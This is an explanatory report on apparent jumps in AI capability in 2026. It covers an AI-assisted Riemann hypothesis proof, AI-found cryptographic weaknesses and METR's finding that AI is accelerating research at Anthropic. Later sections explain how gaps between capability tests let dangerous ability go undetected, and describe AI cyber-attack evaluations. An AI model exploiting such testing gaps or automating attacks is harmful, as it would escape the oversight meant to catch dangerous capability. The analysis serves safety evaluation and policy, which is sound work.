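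A Lean proof also does not give anyone an understanding of why the theorem is true. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered all the mathematics involved. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, criticised him for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. This lack of understanding has already caused trouble for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven problems, including Riemann and Navier–Stokes. Its rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, and they have no category for a proof that a computer has certified but nobody yet understands. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

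### How surprising the results were

A year earlier, leading mathematicians had seen nothing like this from AI. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, then withdrew the claim because the model had only found existing solutions. According to SoylentNews, Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, saw AI mainly as a time-saving assistant. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, compared problem 124 to a competition question and said it was not an example of AI solving a really hard or important open problem.

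Anthropic came closest to making a failed forecast. In August 2026, it announced that Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis, but said it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Alpöge had a proof three months later. Anthropic's forecast was about particular methods, and Bloom and Tao were describing the systems of 2025, so none of them had predicted when AI would solve such a problem. Their remarks show that experts were surprised, but they don't show by how many years.

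Weaker results came before the full proof. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the line with real part 1 but doesn't place them all at real part 1/2. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". The two announcements were 45 days apart, which is very little warning, but they still fit Christiano's view that a slightly worse version usually comes first.

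Alpöge's own account also describes a gradual process. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he worked with Claude for months and listed intermediate steps in October and November. He chose the general approach, and Claude "far outpaced" him only near the end. A list of solved problems leaves out this process because an incomplete proof doesn't count as a solution. Steady progress can therefore produce a sudden success, as it can with exact-match scores.

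Mathematicians may also have been getting close to solving the problem themselves. On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof, the product of nearly 12 years' work without AI. Conrad thought it credible, but he was Masullo's doctoral adviser and so is not a fully neutral judge.

### How a better algorithm weakens a key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Designers choose a key length by estimating how many operations the best known attack would take and adding a margin. For most systems, nobody has proved that a faster attack is impossible, and people trust them because many experts have looked for one and failed.

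Suppose the best known attack on a system takes 2^128 operations. A computer performing 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest scientific supercomputers, would need about 11 trillion years. Now suppose someone finds an attack that takes 2^100 operations.

1. The new attack needs 2^28 times fewer operations, or about 270 million times fewer.
2. The same computer would now need about 40,000 years, and a thousand such computers would need 40.
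3. If computing power doubles every two years, attackers would have had to wait 28 doublings, or 56 years, for the same gain.

By AI Impacts' measure, the discovery would be a 56-year discontinuity if attacks had previously become easier only through better hardware. A key 28% longer would restore the security margin if the exponent grows in proportion to key length. But every device has to adopt the longer key, and messages an attacker has already recorded remain protected only by the old key.

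In July 2026, Anthropic published a real case of this kind, in which its Mythos Preview model found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed new standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's estimate of the computation needed for an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38 for the smallest version, from 2^150 to 2^108 for the middle one and from 2^288 to 2^182 for the largest. The two larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody was relying on HAWK yet. Anthropic stresses in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that no software in use had to change.

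The same announcement included a result about a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Claude took about a week to find it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a practical attack is much easier to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers the key. He adds that a Lean proof can help with subtler results, but only if the theorem expresses the right claim.

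### Schedules built around quantum computers

Much of the internet relies on RSA, an encryption system that is secure only while nobody can quickly factor a very large number into the two primes that produced it. Researchers have known since the mid-1990s that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do this. Governments have therefore planned to replace RSA and similar systems with post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers, before anyone can build one that powerful.

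An American executive order of June 2026 gives the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to adopt post-quantum key exchange and until the end of 2031 to adopt post-quantum digital signatures. Other systems have until 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also aims to finish the transition by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

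These dates have to allow for data that must stay secret for a long time. A medical record encrypted with RSA in 2034 that must stay private for ten years is safe only if RSA holds until 2044. The schedules are based on the assumption that the main danger before then is better quantum hardware. But a new algorithm for ordinary computers could break RSA without a quantum computer, and new quantum algorithms can reduce the size of the quantum computer that an attacker needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper dated 23 November 2026 in which researchers used AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient.

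### What the lattice papers show

The alarm of late November started with several results on lattices that Anthropic had sent to a group of cryptographers. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions, and two of the new post-quantum standards depend on them. Before the company published anything, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA, a different kind of cryptography. Elon Musk repeated the rumours to his nearly 240 million followers. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* describes security teams preparing for an emergency with almost no facts.

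The papers appeared on 30 November and had nothing to do with RSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by independent experts, found that the main result was a quantum algorithm for which the number of operations grows much more slowly than expected as certain lattice problems get larger. At the sizes used in practice, the algorithm is far worse than older attacks. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards.

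An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old attack takes 2^*n* operations for a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 operations and the new one takes 2^640, so the new one is slower. At *n* = 4,096, the old attack takes 2^4096 operations and the new one takes 2^1440, which is far fewer but still too many to carry out.

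The group thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon but couldn't say whether they would ever threaten the standards. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the two standards use. But it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

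### The warning of 2 December and what followed

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. Its central claim, quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that the discoveries did not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography. The Paypers (2026) notes that the statement doesn't name the affected systems or set new deadlines.

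At first it was unclear whether the agencies' warning referred to the lattice papers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI clarified in a joint statement that it referred to their own discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered, independently of the other's, that some cryptographic systems in use on the internet are weaker than people had thought. The flaws are mathematical, have nothing to do with the lattice papers and leave the American post-quantum standards untouched.

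The companies have not disclosed which systems are affected, how much easier an attack becomes, or whether it would need a quantum computer. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't check the claims or calculate the size of this jump the way they can for HAWK.

In its guidance of 2 December, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. That would be strange advice if the agency knew of a practical attack on RSA at any normal key size. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which had expected to take several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. This suggests they take the weaknesses seriously but don't expect attacks within weeks.

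### The case for calm

Cryptographers who urged calm were right about the rumour. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT professor who hosted the workshop where experts discussed the lattice results, said some claims on social media were exaggerated and others wrong, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. No laboratory has claimed to have broken RSA at the common key size of 2,048 bits.

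The best public example of AI-assisted work on RSA is somewhat reassuring. In September, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. A 2,048-bit key takes roughly 30 billion times as much work by the usual formula for the best published method, so the same chips would need close to a billion years.

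But a lack of evidence for one result doesn't rule out others. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that they had found real weaknesses, though they did not describe these as a break. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had passed on the rumour about RSA and later struck it out, but he had also written that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories were holding back important results in cryptography, and he seems to have been right about that.

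Green made a more hopeful argument in July, writing that there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is already replacing its old systems and can still choose among new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). The review group wants AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. That would make failed attempts informative, as long as the companies publish them.

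### Steady progress and sudden weaknesses

The public evidence points to very fast progress in mathematical ability, but not clearly to a jump. FrontierMath scores, the quasi-Riemann result and the work on HAWK all came before the warning, and AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. A trend break is quite possible, but nobody had been measuring how hard an open problem AI could solve, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the recent one.

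The security of a particular system can still fall suddenly, even if AI gets steadily better at finding mathematical flaws. A system with a hidden flaw stays just as strong until some model is barely good enough to find it. Its strength then drops at once, perhaps by the equivalent of decades of hardware progress. Human mathematicians have always been able to cause such drops, which is why cryptographers use security margins and keep testing one another's work. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes cryptography as "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence."

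The migration schedules were the weaker framework because they were based on progress in quantum hardware, while better algorithms were also increasing the danger. Smooth progress in AI would also have exposed this mistake. Earlier deadlines reduce the risk from the old cryptographic systems, but they don't protect against flaws that someone may find in the new ones.

For those, the review group recommends systems that let their owners replace an algorithm quickly, and hybrids that combine two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing before it was replaced, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The real figure would probably be higher, since one capable model can search both schemes for flaws.

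## AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, the loop behind Vinge's prediction, is the mechanism that people most often expect to make AI progress jump. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. People now usually call this loop recursive self-improvement. For decades, people could argue about it only from models and analogies, such as human evolution. In 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

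### Good's loop as an equation

Good's conclusion depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. Economists who study research express this in an equation:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of the software, and doubling it halves the training compute needed to produce a model of a given ability. *R* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast, while a lower value means some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out.

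If research effort stays constant, growth slows as *A* rises. AI companies have avoided this so far by adding researchers and chips every year. Good's loop begins when AI does the research, because better software then also means more research effort. Suppose that *R* rises exactly in proportion to *A*:

1. The two powers of *A* combine, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β).
2. Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β).
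3. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates.
4. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Small differences between them add up over ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The first doubling here takes 12 months.

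| λ − β | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 42 months | 20 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. This is an explosion in the mathematical sense, although no real process gets that far. But the curve has no jumps, and the first four doublings take about 39 months instead of 48. Someone watching for an explosion would at first see only a mild acceleration, which could easily have other causes.

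### Chips, experiments and data

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a richer version of this equation to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The narrower term helps because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement to one that has fully automated it. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration, since ideas might run out faster than the number of AI researchers grows.

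The simple equation treats research effort as a single number, but research needs several things, and the scarcest can hold back the rest. Experiments use most of an AI company's research computing. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but the company had the same chips to test them on, *R* would rise by less than ten times. The size of the increase depends on how far choosing experiments better can make up for not being able to run more of them. Two of the paper's authors tried to estimate this, but their results were inconclusive.

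The supply of chips may also limit how much a new idea helps. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress had been about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models, but about 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, a company that invents them faster still has to wait for larger data centres. But the pattern may simply reflect what researchers were looking for, since they had little reason to search for algorithms that work well on few chips when more chips were arriving every year.

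AI is also likely to help with some parts of research much more than others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, an overall efficiency gain of about 80%. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, a gain of only 9%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could also help with the first step. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model.

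Data could be another bottleneck, although AI may be able to produce some of it. In the longer run, revenue from better models eases several of these limits by paying for more chips and data. That feedback loop is slower because it requires building data centres.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their calculation is easier to follow in terms of one doubling of software:

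1. Software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. This suggests that λ and β are roughly equal, so research effort has to double each time software does.
2. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points double research effort, which works out at roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with reports from Anthropic's engineers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, models scored 16 points higher and engineers estimated a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

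The 9% that engineers reported is below the 15% threshold, but the threshold itself is uncertain. The cited estimates of software progress range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, and at 10-fold the threshold would fall to about 7%, below what the engineers reported. However, if total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold should be higher than 15%. One sign that it may be is OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but it can't yet establish whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

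### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing, staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews.

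The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

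Even if all 1.9 years of progress had arrived on the last day, the discontinuity would be 0.9 years, far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. If METR is right, AI progress has had its second trend break in about two years, this one at Anthropic.

### Twice as fast as what?

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Either the rest of the industry has sped up less than Anthropic, or Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow, a possibility METR itself mentions.

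The earlier pace may be a misleading baseline because Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025. For more than half of METR's baseline period, Anthropic's models followed the older, slower trend. At Epoch AI's rates of 6 points a year without reasoning and 14 with it, a company that only kept up the faster rate after October 2025 would seem to have accelerated by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.5, depending on whether the small jump that came with reasoning models counts as earlier progress. METR's central estimate is 1.9, so the baseline could explain a good part of the acceleration but probably not all of it.

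The estimate also relies on models that the public has never used. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. thezvi points out that the public models alone could also be explained by progress jumping once with Claude Mythos and then continuing at its old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. This is an example of the hidden progress that Ord worried about.

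Revenue may offer a check on AI progress that is independent of benchmark scores, since customers pay for what models can do, but total revenue growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. He explains that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. For example, if one company with 90% of revenue grew 3.5-fold every year and another with 10% grew tenfold, their combined growth would rise from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold and then 6.6-fold.

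### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but not fast enough to explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it describes this figure as very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps with research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In an earlier account of its research, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still far behind them at choosing goals. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person more than four hours.

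In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and one person's productivity is different from a company's pace. In the spring, reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised the company for drawing conclusions from a small, loosely worded staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

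A 12-fold gain for individuals could translate into only about a twofold gain for the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people, chips and other inputs combine in the way economists commonly assume, making the people 12 times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but they would also be compatible with a smaller one if employees overstate their own gains or experiments limit research more than this formula assumes.

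METR's result applies to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns it may be overstating the acceleration, because progress on "messy" tasks could be slower. Cunningham and colleagues think it quite plausible that AI will get better at improving algorithms well before it gets better at most economically valuable work. In that case, Anthropic's research could speed up a great deal with little effect on a law firm or a hospital. Spillovers are possible, for example if a system looking for better benchmark scores discovered a way for models to keep learning after release.

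### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It could also freely publish its main conclusions, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

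An outsider can therefore read that METR believes Anthropic is moving about twice as fast, but can't reconstruct why. The problem is worst for the conclusion that matters most for the future. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this. METR says that it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together, and outsiders can't try without seeing it.

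Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is reasonable, since the most convincing evidence that a technique speeds up research is a description of the technique. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust the judgement of a few people. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic, which chose what to remove, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

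McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including how it stands against its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from July had already crossed that policy's early-warning threshold. The analysis would be most useful to outsiders if it included the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for: how fast software efficiency is growing, how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They think companies could safely publish these figures, but Anthropic may disagree because all three bear directly on what is driving the speed-up.

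### A speed-up that forecasters gave less than 4%

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. Its members had since moved their forecasts to later dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain how METR's assessment changed their minds.

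They infer from it that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Roughly, a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. The new figure is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They stress that speeding up progress by 1.7 times takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If salaries are a third of research costs, employees would have to become about five times as productive.

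Most of the other forecasts also erred towards slow progress, as Cotra's January forecast of time horizons did. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

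But the 1.7 combines an uncertain measurement with a guess about causes. If the true acceleration were 1.4, as METR found using all developers' models, attributing 80% of it to AI would put AI's contribution at about 1.3, where Greenblatt's range ends. Forecasters with good reasons for their earlier view should therefore have moved only part of the way towards METR's number. thezvi, however, thinks the speed-up was already obvious and that anyone who changed their mind a lot in November had been wrong before.

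Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts a lot. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though the group thinks the industry urgently should.

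| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

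The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems, because all of them use data from the same period, much of it from one company, and two rely on the kind of self-reports that METR considered very weak evidence. The simpler methods also leave out the effect of AI speeding up its own development, so their dates could be too late if that effect is strong.

The last row has a more serious problem. Lifland and colleagues take its date only from the simulated futures that contain an event to which the model gave less than a 4% chance. This is the right procedure if the model was sound and the world turned out to be one of its unusual cases. If the model was wrong about how automation works, those futures share the mistake. The group has looked for the cause of its error but reached no strong conclusions, and it calls the analysis highly preliminary. The February date, the earliest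 in the table, also leaves out the group's belief that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. Adding that as a second condition makes the predicted date later.

### One acceleration or a loop

A single doubling of pace fits two explanations. Anthropic may have gained a one-off benefit by handing much of its programming to agents, in which case the pace should settle at the new level. Or each model may be speeding up work on the next, in which case the pace should keep rising. If Anthropic made about two more years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, by October 2027, that would suggest a one-off benefit. Three or four years' worth would suggest that each model is speeding up the next, provided that the company had not also begun adding chips and staff more quickly. METR's interval is so wide that a few months of new data are unlikely to show which explanation is right.

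The employee polls allow a rough test of whether the loop can sustain itself. The reported productivity gain doubled from about 6-fold with Mythos 5 to 12-fold with the best internal model a few months later. If these numbers measured research effort, the loop would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition as long as the newer model was no more than 4.5 ECI points better. But if people account for only a third of research effort, doubling their productivity raises the total by 26%, and the newer model could be no more than about 1.5 points better. Epoch AI's trend line rises that much in under six weeks. Under this second, more realistic assumption, the loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself, although the polls and the formula are rough enough that this could be wrong.

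Anthropic could get much better evidence from an experiment that randomly assigned research teams either its newest model or the previous one, gave each team the same number of chips, and compared how much they improved training efficiency over several months. If the newer model were one ECI point better and its teams made 15% more progress, the condition would be met or nearly met. The teams would have to work on whole projects, since an experiment limited to coding would miss the bottlenecks in choosing and running experiments. It would also matter whether the advantage lasted after the teams had made the easy improvements, because a temporary speedup looks the same as a self-sustaining one until it stalls.

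Such evidence would come from inside the company, and existing rules would not necessarily reveal it. Regulators can't detect this acceleration through a law based on training compute, because METR found that training compute was not what changed. That would be true whether the benefit was one-off or part of a loop, and whether progress was slow or fast.

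## Company safety thresholds and the pauses of 2026

The leading AI developers have also written their own safety policies, which depend on what a model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it. Developers test their models for a few dangerous abilities, and if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance, the policy requires stronger safeguards. The weak point is timing, because a developer has to detect that a model has reached the threshold before the model can do serious harm.

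### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind has two thresholds. A model rated "High" would make an existing danger significantly worse, so OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could create an unprecedented danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

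In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can, without human help, build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems from zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't know about. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

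The rating process has four steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests, using the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Certain scores, fixed in advance, indicate that the model may have reached a threshold.
2. If the results are unclear, experts or outside organisations can investigate further.
3. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and recommends a rating and safeguards.
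4. OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since a better harness may later get more out of the same model. Results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that this effect can be large.

### What the interval between tests assumes

OpenAI ties its tests mainly to deployments, though it can also test a model partway through training if forecasts suggest a severe risk. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. Between tests, a developer relies on the last result, so the safety buffer has to cover any progress made since.

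Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points, models gain 10 points every six months, and a company tests every six months with a threshold of 90. A model that scores 89 falls just below the threshold, but the score at the next test is 99, so the company can still act before models become dangerous.

If the rate of progress doubled, models would improve as much in six months as they used to in a year, and they would score 109 on the next test. They would have become dangerous after a little over three months without anyone knowing. Testing every three months would solve this, because models would score 99 on the first test, just before becoming dangerous.

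A jump is harder to deal with. If ability rises from 89 to 104 the day after a test, testing every three months would shorten the time in which nobody knows about the danger, but wouldn't prevent it. The company would need a wider buffer, or would have to test every new version before anyone used it.

New versions also appear faster than reports. The three internal models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026 could all have fallen between two six-monthly reports. In its *Progress Report*, METR argues for assessing a whole company periodically instead of assessing each model at its public release. This would cover internal models but still leave gaps between assessments.

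### Cyber ability above two trends

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks cyber ability with a time horizon like METR's, measured at an 80% success rate. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI thought the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, AISI calculated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown 5.9-fold a year. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and each was substantially above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

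Even the February revision was enough to undermine a safety buffer. A company that expected a doubling every 8 months would size its buffer for 1.7-fold growth between tests six months apart. With a doubling every 4.7 months, growth over that period would be 2.4-fold, and the buffer would run out after three and a half months.

AISI's tasks had become too easy to measure precisely how far above the trends the two models were. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

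AISI also runs larger exercises on simulated company networks. In April, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them. AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second exercise, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-defended targets. But they do show that ability can rise noticeably between two versions of one model, a change that a company would miss if it tested only new releases.

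### How large the Mythos jump was

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's version of the ECI in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months. The title's eight months comes from Anthropic's calculation that growth had become 4.28 times as fast, but that ratio falls to 1.86 if the new trend starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6.

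AI Impacts' method gives a smaller discontinuity of about five months. By Anthropic's own numbers, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above the trend, so there was no sign yet that Mythos had sped up progress on Anthropic's other models.

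Marcus, citing a graph by Naam, wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. That description is defensible on a broad index. He also suspected that much of the recent progress in coding came from tools, such as programs that run and check code, and not from the models themselves.

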